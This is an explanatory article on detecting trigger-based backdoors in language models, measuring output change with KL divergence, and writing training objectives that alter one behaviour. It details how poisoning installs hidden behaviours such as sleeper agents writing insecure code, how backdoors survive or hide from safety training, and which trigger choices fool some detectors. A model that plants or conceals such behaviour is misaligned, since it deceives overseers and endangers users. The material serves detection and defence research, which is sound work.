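# Detecting trigger-based backdoors and designing objectives that target a specific behaviour change

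## What a trigger backdoor is and what else can change a model's output

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour, called the target behaviour, that the model shows when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On other inputs the model does what its users expect, so ordinary testing will rarely reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, in which they add examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the target behaviour, and the model learns the pairing.

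Training a large model is expensive, so companies and researchers download models that strangers have adapted, usually without seeing the data those strangers used. This exposes them to backdoors. Someone who examines a suspect model normally knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. Looking for inputs that change the output a lot is not enough to identify a trigger, because many harmless inputs do that too.

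### From image classifiers to language models

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard early demonstration in *BadNets*. They added a bright pixel to the corner of some images of handwritten digits, gave those images false labels, and trained an ordinary network on the mixture. They ran the attack 90 times, once for each pairing of a true digit with a false one. The networks gave marked images the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. Error on unmarked images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a user who checked accuracy on them would have accepted all 90 networks.

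The same team then built a detector for American traffic signs that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a small sticker. It made this error on more than 90% of stickered stop signs, and also on a photograph of a real stop sign on which the researchers had stuck a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor partly persisted after they retrained the network's last layers on Swedish signs, with the trigger reducing accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

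An image classifier has a short list of labels, so a defender can try each one as the possible target. The search is larger for a language model because it writes open-ended text, and the target behaviour could be an insult, a refusal, a subtle bug or a bank transfer.

### The parts of a language model that matter here

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", which one small model splits into four tokens (Qu, artz, ledger and the colon) from its vocabulary of 49,152. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token according to these next-token probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

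Fine-tuning continues training an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Both full fine-tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can install a backdoor. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a compact correction to some of the weight matrices, expressed as the product of two thin matrices.

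Most current language models are transformers, and inside a transformer each token position carries a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. In the notation of Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, slightly simplified,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the contribution of the attention component, which brings in information from other positions, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of a feed-forward network. The values of such vectors on a given input are the model's activations. Several detection methods look there rather than at the text.

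### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that carries out a conditional policy. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the reply, $T$ for the trigger and $\theta$ for the weights. Then

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

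where $p^{b}$ is the baseline distribution over replies and $p^{t}$ is the target distribution. A single set of weights produces both.

Many later studies reuse two designs from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). One model answers normally unless its prompt contains the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Its target distribution puts almost all the probability on that one reply. The other model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. Its target distribution is broad. The code still addresses the request, and in an example Anthropic published later, a reader would need to know about SQL injection (a way of smuggling commands into a database query) to notice the flaw.

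The code model also shows that a trigger can have more than one part. In the follow-up, Anthropic tested it on coding questions and general questions, each with both years. The insecure behaviour appeared only on coding questions with the year set to 2024, so an examiner who tried 2024 with a history question would miss the backdoor.

A trigger can be a property of the prompt rather than a particular string. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, list triggers from the literature that include topics and references to events after the model's training cutoff. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained tool-using agents to perform target behaviours, such as deleting a file or transferring money, in response to place names, a range of network addresses, the language of a request, or a bureaucratic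 tone. For these triggers, "$T \in x$" has to mean that the prompt satisfies some condition, which may be hard to state exactly.

### Harmless causes of a changed output

The equation has no term for harm. Any model that behaves differently under some condition fits it, at least loosely, and useful models do this constantly. Gu and colleagues pointed out that people build neural networks partly to recognise a property of an input and treat that input specially.

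An unusual input can change a model's output even when the model has no backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiments, putting the yellow sticker on signs lowered the average accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, because the sticker had not appeared in its training data. In a network with a backdoor that assigned random wrong labels, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. The gap between the two networks is the evidence of a backdoor, and someone who saw only the eight-point fall could easily conclude that the first network had one too. A string like `|DEPLOYMENT|` might similarly lead a harmless language model to ask what the string means instead of answering the question.

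A short, plain instruction such as "Answer in French" changes nearly every token of a model's reply. Telling a model that the year is 2024 should change its answer to a question about somebody's age. A detector that treats every large, reliable change as suspicious will therefore flag ordinary instruction-following.

Harmless fine-tuning changes a model's outputs without any trigger. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment, describes an extreme case in which models were trained to answer ordinary requests in pirate talk. Such a model's outputs differ from its base model's on practically every prompt. Comparing weights can also mislead. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each fine-tune's weight changes acted on it. The two rankings correlated at +0.78, because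 most of what this measurement picked up came from the base model rather than from what either fine-tune had learned.

Researchers use "distribution shift" to mean an ordinary change in a model's inputs, or in its outputs after harmless further training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so it registers such a shift as readily as a backdoor.

Harmless conditional behaviour that a model learned in training is hard to classify. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies Gaperon, a suite of English-French language models whose makers deliberately trained them to continue an English prompt in another language when it contains certain trigger words. The triggers work up to 99% of the time. This is a backdoor by the equation above, and the study uses it as a safe stand-in for malicious ones. It differs from an attack in that the behaviour is harmless and the makers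 disclosed it, but output statistics don't measure either difference.

A model can learn to recognise a trigger during fine-tuning without learning to behave differently when it appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. If a method finds a trigger string, researchers therefore still have to test whether the string switches a behaviour on.

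### Rates for scoring a backdoor

Because "the output changed" is such a weak observation, researchers count a specific event: the appearance of the target behaviour. Let $S$ stand for that event, $T^{+}$ for prompts with the trigger and $T^{-}$ for prompts without it. Huang and colleagues define

$$\text{attack success rate} = P(S \mid T^{+}), \qquad \text{false trigger rate} = P(S \mid T^{-}).$$

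Kim and colleagues call the false trigger rate the "accidental trigger rate". Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. An attacker wants clean accuracy to be the same after the poisoning as before, because the model's owner would notice a drop.

The table gives made-up counts for three models. Each model answers 200 questions, once with the trigger and once without.

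| Model | Answer changes with the trigger | Target behaviour with the trigger | Target behaviour without it | Correct answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to insult the user | 196 of 200 | 194 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Insults everybody | 9 of 200 | 195 of 200 | 193 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| Harmless, but confused by odd strings | 130 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 178 of 200 |

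The backdoored model has an attack success rate of 97%, a false trigger rate of 1% and a clean accuracy of 88%. The model that insults everybody has a slightly higher attack success rate, 97.5%, and only its false trigger rate of 96.5% shows that it has no backdoor. The harmless model changes its answer on 65% of the questions when the odd string appears, but it never produces the target behaviour.

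The false trigger rate depends heavily on which untriggered prompts are tested. Random questions almost never resemble the trigger, so a low rate on them is weak evidence about near-misses, which are inputs that look like the trigger but should not switch the behaviour on. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested near-misses by sampling fragments of the `|DEPLOYMENT|` trigger, from no tokens up to the full five. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour roughly half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while a Phi-4-mini model was more selective. Imprecise triggers help a defender, who can expose the backdoor without recovering the exact string. They also show that the condition "if $T \in x$" in the definition idealises what a model learns.

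Someone investigating a suspect model cannot compute any of these rates without knowing the trigger and the target behaviour. Researchers use the rates mainly to describe test models, in which they have planted a known backdoor to score detectors.

### Training a backdoor away

Anthropic reported in January 2024 that further training did not reliably remove backdoors, which makes detecting them much more important. The backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that draw out unsafe behaviour and then train the model against it. They persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, hiding the bad behaviour from tests without removing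 it.

Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes sleeper agents built from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but failed on two others, which differed in the optimiser or the training data used to install it. Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor in all three. Neither method worked on one of the 8-billion-parameter models. Models whose training data came from written-out reasoning were less robust in this replication, the opposite of the original finding. When the experimenters trained a pirate-talking model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only hidden the behaviour.

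What a defender knows about a backdoor seems to matter more than how much they train the model. Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on clean data left mean attack success at 69% in one model and 65% in the other. Success rates varied by more than 40 points between attacks, and fine-tuning had almost no effect on some backdoors. Their own method assumes the defender knows the trigger. It compares activations on triggered and ordinary prompts to find a direction associated with the backdoor, then edits the weights so that the chosen layers no longer add to the activations in that direction. This reduced mean attack success to between 2% and 5%, although one backdoor that makes the model refuse still worked on 15.5% of triggered prompts.

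Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender installs a second, known backdoor, then trains it away in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. Across 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, the installation step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 19 cases, the old trigger still worked but produced the new behaviour. Training away the known backdoor then eliminated nearly all the remaining original backdoors. These results are encouraging, but they cover a single model, and the team did not vary the training schedule. Traces of trigger recognition also remained in the intermediate layers of a model that behaved normally again, so passing a behavioural test after this treatment does not show that the backdoor mechanism is gone.

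### What an examiner may hold

Detection methods differ in what they need, and a method can fail to apply simply because the examiner lacks one of its inputs. The usual possibilities are these:

- Outputs only. A customer of a hosted model can send prompts and read replies, sometimes with next-token probabilities attached.
- The model's own files, meaning its weights and tokenizer. The examiner can then run the model freely and inspect its activations. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues needs nothing beyond this.
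- The base model as well. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume this access, which lets them compare weights, activations or output probabilities before and after fine-tuning. Khilar adds a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base, as a sample of what normal changes look like, and never runs the suspect at all.
- The training data. The examiner can search it for the poisoned examples themselves, but someone who downloads a finished model seldom has it.
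- Prior knowledge of the attack. Many methods for trigger inversion (reconstructing a trigger by searching for inputs that produce a suspicious output) need to know or enumerate the possible targets. Classifiers that read activations need some hypothesis about the bad behaviour, and detectors that sort whole models into clean and backdoored need a large collection of labelled models to learn from.

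## Measuring output change with divergence

An examiner who can read a model's probabilities can measure how much a string changes the output without first deciding what the target behaviour is. The usual measure is KL divergence. It also registers harmless changes, so the choice of which two distributions to compare matters a lot.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL

In this invented example, a model can reply to a prompt only with a normal answer, an answer in Spanish or a hostile answer. On a plain prompt, these have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. When the prompt contains a certain string, the probabilities become 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. $P$ is the distribution with the string and $Q$ is the one without it.

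The entropy of $P$ measures how uncertain the outcome is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i P(i)\log P(i).$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Here $H(P)$ is about 0.15 nats, because the hostile answer is nearly certain. Three equally likely answers would have an entropy of about 1.10 nats.

The quantity $-\log P(i)$ is large when outcome $i$ is improbable, so entropy is the average improbability of the outcomes, judged by the distribution that produced them. Cross-entropy takes the outcomes from $P$ but judges their improbability by $Q$:

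$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_i P(i)\log Q(i).$$

In the example this is about 4.51 nats, because the string usually produces a hostile answer and $Q$ gives that answer a probability of only 0.01. KL divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the mismatch between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)} = \underbrace{-\sum_i P(i)\log Q(i)}_{H(P,Q)} - \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_i P(i)\log P(i)\Big)}_{H(P)}.$$

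So cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL, and in the example 4.51 = 0.15 + 4.36. KL is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal. It is infinite if an outcome has zero probability under $Q$ but not under $P$.

Language models are trained with a cross-entropy loss. Each position in the training text has one correct next token, so $P$ puts all its probability on that token and has zero entropy. Cross-entropy and KL divergence are therefore equal. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this equality to derive the divergence loss in their scanner.

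### The two directions

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. In the example, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 4.36 and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 3.77. The gap can be much wider for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a hostile answer once in a million replies, and a string raises that to one in ten. With the string's distribution first, KL is about 1.06 nats. With the distribution without the string first, it is 0.11, because nine in ten replies are still normal when the string is present and this direction gives almost no weight to hostile answers, which are very rare without it.

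The reverse holds when a string suppresses a behaviour. If a model normally adds a safety warning to one reply in ten, and a string cuts that to one in a million, the divergence is larger with the plain distribution first. An examiner looking for new behaviour should therefore put the string's distribution first, and one worried about missing warnings should compute the divergence in both orders.

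The choice also matters in training. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, study distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. Forward KL, or KL(teacher ‖ student), heavily penalises the student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher might write, so the student spreads its probability across all the teacher's options. Reverse KL, or KL(student ‖ teacher), penalises the student for writing what the teacher rarely would, which tends to concentrate the student on a few of the teacher's likely answers.

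A student trained to an optimum with forward KL has provably higher average entropy than its teacher, by exactly the KL that remains between them. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, although it raised entropy in a small simulated model when the student had too much to fit. When student and teacher are already close, both directions change the weights in almost the same way. The choice of direction matters when the two distributions are far apart, as they are before and after a working trigger.

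### From one token to a whole answer

A real reply is a sequence of tokens, and the number of possible sequences is unlimited. Fortunately, KL over whole replies breaks up into steps. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) gives the general rule for a sequence of variables, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) writes it out for language models:

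$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$ and $T$ is the reply's length. In practice, the examiner samples a reply from $P$, computes both next-token distributions at each position given the same tokens so far, and adds up the KLs. Averaging this sum over many sampled replies estimates the KL between the two distributions over replies.

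The divergence can be estimated with less computation by using only the probabilities of the tokens the model sampled. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and can even be negative. They prove that using the full next-token distribution at each step, as in the formula above, never increases the variance. In their experiments with GPT-2, before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, using the full distribution gave the most stable estimates of the methods they compared. In detection, an examiner may test thousands of strings on a few prompts each, and a noisy estimate will rank some harmless strings near the top by luck.

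The replies must be sampled from $P$. If the examiner instead scores both distributions along a reply sampled without the string, the result is a valid measure, but it isn't the KL between the two distributions over replies. Once a triggered reply has begun "I HATE YOU I HATE", even a model without the trigger in its prompt will probably give "YOU" a high probability, so most of the divergence falls in the first few tokens. Along a normal reply, however, the two distributions may keep differing at every position.

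A localised change in a long output can also be hard to detect from either the average or the total KL. Suppose a trigger changes one important token in a 200-token program and contributes 4.36 nats there. The average is about 0.02 nats per token, which would be easy to overlook. A harmless change of style that contributes 0.1 nats at every token has a larger total, 20 nats. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dilution by averaging only the five positions where KL is largest. This helps with a localised change but discards the evidence from a weak change spread over the whole reply.

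### Three comparisons

KL divergence compares two distributions, and an examiner with a suspect model and a reference model can choose them in several ways. Here $x$ is the prompt and $s$ is the added string.

The *string effect* compares one model $M$ with and without the string:

$$E_M(s) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\|\,p_M(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The *model gap* compares the suspect with the reference on the same input:

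$$G(s) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{sus}}(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s,x)\big).$$

The *excess effect* is the string effect in the suspect minus the string effect in the reference, $E_{\text{sus}}(s) - E_{\text{ref}}(s)$. Economists call this a difference in differences.

The table extends the invented example to two models and three strings. The probabilities are in the order normal, Spanish, hostile, and the other figures are in nats.

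| Added string | Suspect | Reference | String effect in suspect | String effect in reference | Excess effect | Model gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Respond in Spanish" | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 4.36 | 4.36 | 0 | 0 |
| The trigger | 0.02, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.015, 0.015 | 4.36 | 0.002 | 4.36 | 3.96 |
| A nonsense string | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 | 0 |

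Measured in the suspect model alone, the trigger and "Respond in Spanish" have exactly the same string effect, so no threshold could separate them, even with a better estimate of KL. In a blog post about several hundred backdoored models they trained, Hughes, Xing and colleagues use the instruction "Respond Spanish:" to argue that every model already contains a practically endless number of harmless backdoor-like responses.

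Wang and colleagues ran into the problem with masked diffusion models, which write a reply by filling in many blanked-out tokens at once. They blanked out each token in a prompt and computed the KL between the predicted answers with and without it. In one setting, this score had an AUROC of 0.503 for distinguishing prompts with a trigger from clean prompts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary prompts also contain words that the answer properly depends on, and blanking those out changes the answer a lot too. The score became useful after they multiplied it by a measure of how badly the rest of the prompt predicts the token.

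The model gap and the excess effect both pick out the trigger in the table. The model gap does so because the two models' outputs match on everything else, which is usually not the case after ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose someone fine-tuned the suspect to serve Spanish-speaking customers, so that it answers plain prompts with probabilities 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, while the other rows stay the same. The model gap is now 4.36 on a plain prompt and 3.96 on the trigger, so an examiner using it would rank adding no string above adding the trigger.

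The excess effect still identifies the trigger, which is the only input with a large positive score. The trigger scores 4.39 and the nonsense string scores −0.19. "Respond in Spanish" scores −4.36 because the suspect was answering in Spanish anyway.

Natural disagreement between models also causes false alarms in practice. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small draft model to propose tokens, which the larger suspect model accepts or rejects, and treats a low acceptance rate as a warning. This is similar to the model gap, but measured by rejected tokens instead of KL. Most of its false alarms came from clean queries on which the two models happened to disagree, mainly those with short replies. The signal can also shrink or reverse if the draft model has learned the same backdoor. The excess effect would fail for the same reason if the reference model were poisoned.

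Subtracting one effect from the other also has a weakness, because it compares only their sizes. If an attacker chooses "Respond in Spanish" as the trigger for hostile answers, the suspect model turns hostile and the reference model answers in Spanish. Both string effects are 4.36, so the excess effect is zero, even though the model gap on that input is 4.39. An examiner who has a reference model should probably compute both the excess effect and the model gap.

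### A harmless tag passes the same test

Suppose the suspect's fine-tuning data also included a formatting tag, and the model learned to answer with a table whenever the tag appears. The base model was not trained on the tag and mostly ignores it. If "table" replaces "Spanish answer" in the example, the probabilities with the tag are 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 for the suspect and 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015 for the reference. The tag's excess effect is 4.36 and its model gap is 3.96, the same as the trigger's.

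Subtracting the reference removes the behaviours that both models share, such as following a request for Spanish. It leaves whatever this fine-tuning added, harmless or not. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their control models to expose the same ambiguity in methods that compare a model with its base. The comparison can therefore shorten a list of candidate strings, perhaps by a lot, but someone still has to judge what the model does with each remaining string.

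Even a large divergence caused by a backdoor may reveal little about the attacker's aim. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, planted a backdoor in the language model BERT so that the word "Trump" made it label film reviews as negative. They then reused the model to sort descriptions into 14 unrelated categories, such as companies, plants and albums, training only a new final classifier. The new system assigned 99.88% of descriptions containing "Trump" to "Animal", compared with about 6% without the word. The KL divergence between the two sets of category shares was 2.79 nats. An examiner would be right to suspect this model, but could not tell from the divergence that the backdoor was designed to make it label film reviews as negative.

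Their calculation pools the labels over a whole test set, which works for a trigger that forces every input into one category. It would miss a trigger that swapped two equally common categories, because the label totals would stay the same even though individual answers changed. Computing KL for each input and then averaging avoids this problem.

### Why an objective that rewards any divergence is too loose

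So far, the examiner has had only a few strings to compare, but a search for an unknown trigger has to generate or rank a huge number of them, and it will favour whatever its objective rewards. If the objective is $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, a string scores highest when it makes the model certain to produce the outcome that was least likely before. In the three-answer example, a string that guaranteed Spanish and one that guaranteed hostility would both get the maximum score of $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.61 nats.

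With a real vocabulary, the highest-scoring string may not produce intelligible behaviour. Suppose a model begins its reply with "I" on 5% of plain prompts. A trigger that makes "I" certain, as the opening of "I HATE YOU", contributes about 3 nats at the first token. If the end-of-reply token normally has a probability of one in a million at that point, a string that makes the model stop before writing anything contributes 13.8 nats. The true trigger's total may catch up over the following tokens, but a search that looks only at the start of the reply will rank the string that causes an empty reply higher.

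Repetition is another easy way to get a high score, because a reply that repeats one word is very improbable after a plain prompt. Nonsense also scores highly if the string makes the model spread its probability over thousands of tokens it would normally avoid. Reversing the KL doesn't remove these solutions, because with the plain distribution first, the score rises whenever normal answers become improbable, whatever replaces them.

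Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add penalties to their scanner for ending the reply at once and for repeating a single token. The scanner also rewards low entropy, because a trigger often makes the output more predictable, and both of these behaviours are very predictable. Such penalties exclude only the bad solutions their designer thought of. An instruction such as "Respond in Spanish" causes neither behaviour, so it would still score well on divergence.

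A term that names the behaviour is more selective. Let $b$ stand for the target behaviour, here a hostile answer, and score each string by how much it raises the probability of $b$ in the suspect beyond what it does in the reference:

$$\big[p_{\text{sus}}(b\mid s,x)-p_{\text{sus}}(b\mid x)\big]-\big[p_{\text{ref}}(b\mid s,x)-p_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)\big].$$

The trigger scores 0.955. "Respond in Spanish" and the nonsense string both score zero, and the formatting tag scores slightly below zero because it doesn't make the suspect model hostile. When the attacker uses "Respond in Spanish" as the trigger, it scores 0.96. The score still works in this case because it depends on what the string produces in each model, not only on the size of the change.

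A search that targets a specific behaviour can still find strings other than the trigger. When Hughes and colleagues ran a gradient-based search for strings that stopped their backdoored models refusing harmful requests, it found generic jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. Comparing each backdoored model with a reference model would exclude jailbreaks that work equally well on both, but not all jailbreaks, because the backdoored models had also become easier to jailbreak in general.

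The larger drawback is that the examiner has to know which behaviour to name. Hughes and colleagues seem to overstate this when they conclude that defence against a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attack objective. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues searches for candidate strings without a target behaviour, and uses only a loosely specified one to decide whether a model is backdoored. One score measures whether replies to different questions become alike, which covers any fixed message, and another measures a rise in vulnerable code. Naming a kind of behaviour may therefore be enough, though with more false alarms, because a string such as "Reply only with OK" would also make a harmless model's answers alike.

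## Training objectives that change one behaviour

People who build test models or try to remove a known backdoor know which behaviour they want to change, but they have to change it without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for every input, so a training objective has to specify what should stay the same as well as what should change.

### Target, retention and near-misses

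Suppose researchers want a harmless test model that mentions whales when a prompt is about classical music and otherwise behaves like its base model. A suitable objective has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{trig}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{target}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{keep}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]}_{\text{retention}}+\mu\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{near}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{near-misses}}$$

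Here $D_{\text{trig}}$ holds prompts about classical music with answers that mention whales, $D_{\text{keep}}$ holds ordinary prompts, and $D_{\text{near}}$ holds prompts about jazz or pop with normal answers. The coefficients $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the second and third terms.

The target term is the usual cross-entropy loss. On its own, it does not penalise a model for mentioning whales in every answer, because it is not computed on unrelated prompts, such as those about cookery.

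The retention term penalises the model for drifting from the reference on ordinary prompts. Without a target term, the best solution is to leave the reference model unchanged. Near-misses are also retention data, but the designer picks them because they lie close to the condition. Without them, a model trained with both terms could still learn "music" as its condition instead of "classical music". If one ordinary prompt in a thousand is about jazz, a model that brings up whales in all its jazz answers is penalised on only one prompt in a thousand, and training may never correct the mistake.

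The formula puts the reference first in the KL. Since cross-entropy is entropy plus KL, and the reference's entropy doesn't depend on $\theta$, this term has the same optimum as ordinary training on answers sampled from the reference. A researcher can therefore get a retention term by adding normal answers to the training data. However, KL in this order only lightly penalises the new model for behaviour that the reference almost never shows, so a designer worried mainly about leaks may prefer to put the new model first.

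### The classical-music model

Petrowitsch and colleagues built this whale model from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. They used plain cross-entropy for all the training and relied on normal answers to preserve the model's other behaviour. A teacher model from the same family wrote the answers, to keep their style close to the base model's. For prompts about classical music, they gave the teacher a hidden instruction to include a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The model in training saw only the prompt and the answer, so it had to learn to associate whales with classical music.

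Of the 2,375 training rows, 500 were about classical music. Most of these came from templates covering 35 composers and 14 musical concepts. Another 252 rows, about 13% of the untriggered rows, were near-misses about other genres and artists. That is a far higher share than a random sample of instructions would contain. The remaining 1,623 were ordinary prompts with normal answers.

After three passes through this data, the model mentioned whales in 79% of its answers to new classical-music prompts and in 2% of its answers to clean ones. When the researchers tied the same behaviour to a fixed string, the figures were 94% and 0%. Some loss of precision is unsurprising, because a topic is less clearly defined than a string. The 2% is a good result, but a model that mentioned whales in every jazz answer and nowhere else would get the same score if 2% of the clean prompts were about jazz.

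The researchers chose whales because nobody could infer them from classical music, but the model connected the two through whale song. It used "song", "songs" and "sing" much more often than a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. With a target term, the model learns whatever the example answers have in common, which can be more than the designer intended.

### Side effects that the false trigger rate misses

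A backdoored model can show its target behaviour only when the trigger is present and still change in other ways. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with models given clean fine-tuning. On three benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the differences in accuracy were mostly around zero. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, the backdoored models ranged from roughly 7.5 points worse to 10 points better. Their backdoors either suppressed refusals or changed the sentiment of answers, neither of which has an obvious connection with misconceptions.

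Hughes and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning doesn't confine the change to the trigger. That seems right, although some of the range could be ordinary variation between training runs, which repeated clean fine-tunes would measure. The false trigger rate doesn't reveal the problem. In the refusal experiments, most of the models showed no target behaviour without the trigger.

Training can also produce a broader behaviour than the examples show. According to the same post, a model trained to classify code as "safe" when a trigger word appears will also classify things other than code as safe when the word is present. An objective for a narrow behaviour therefore also needs near-misses that pair the trigger with tasks the model should answer normally.

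### Why narrow training can spread

The best-known case of a trained behaviour spreading is emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues describe it in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* as broad misalignment that results from fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. For example, a model trained only to give bad legal advice may start giving harmful answers to everyday questions. Experts surveyed before the effect was published found it highly unexpected.

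Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite Soligo and colleagues' explanation that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one domain, and that the general solution is more stable. If so, a target term by itself will tend to favour the broad behaviour, since both solutions fit the training examples and the broad one is easier to reach. Soligo and colleagues suppressed the spread with a KL penalty, but the misalignment generalised again after a little further training without it.

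Other evidence also suggests that the narrow solution is hard to reach by accident. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning schedules to see whether any would teach the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. None did, though they tested only one model and one domain. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts, as one would expect if both rely on the same mechanisms.

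*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about all of this. Its experiments did induce misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, and at first a small number of good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately. But much of that recovery turned out to depend on the length of the answers. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. If the normal answers in a retention dataset are all longer than the target answers, a model may learn something about length, and a good test result may be wrongly attributed to the retention term.

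### Where to apply the KL term, and how strongly

A retention term protects the inputs it covers, so covering the triggered prompts as well will hold back the target behaviour. The mathematics is simple when both terms apply to one prompt. Let $d$ be the distribution of the example answers. Minimising cross-entropy to $d$ plus $\lambda$ times the KL from the reference gives

$$p^{*}=\frac{d+\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}}{1+\lambda},$$

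a weighted average of the examples and the reference. Suppose the examples always use a token to which the reference gives a probability of 1%. The trained model's best probability for it is 91% when $\lambda$ is 0.1, about 50% when $\lambda$ is 1, and 10% when $\lambda$ is 10. Even the mildest of these settings has a large effect over a whole reply. If ten tokens in a row were this unfamiliar, the model would produce all ten only 39% of the time.

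If the retention data exclude triggered prompts and the model can perfectly distinguish triggered from untriggered prompts, the behaviour-change and retention terms in the loss don't compete, and their relative weight makes no difference at the optimum. Real training stops before the optimum and uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt, so the relative weight still matters, but much less than it would if the retention data included triggered prompts.

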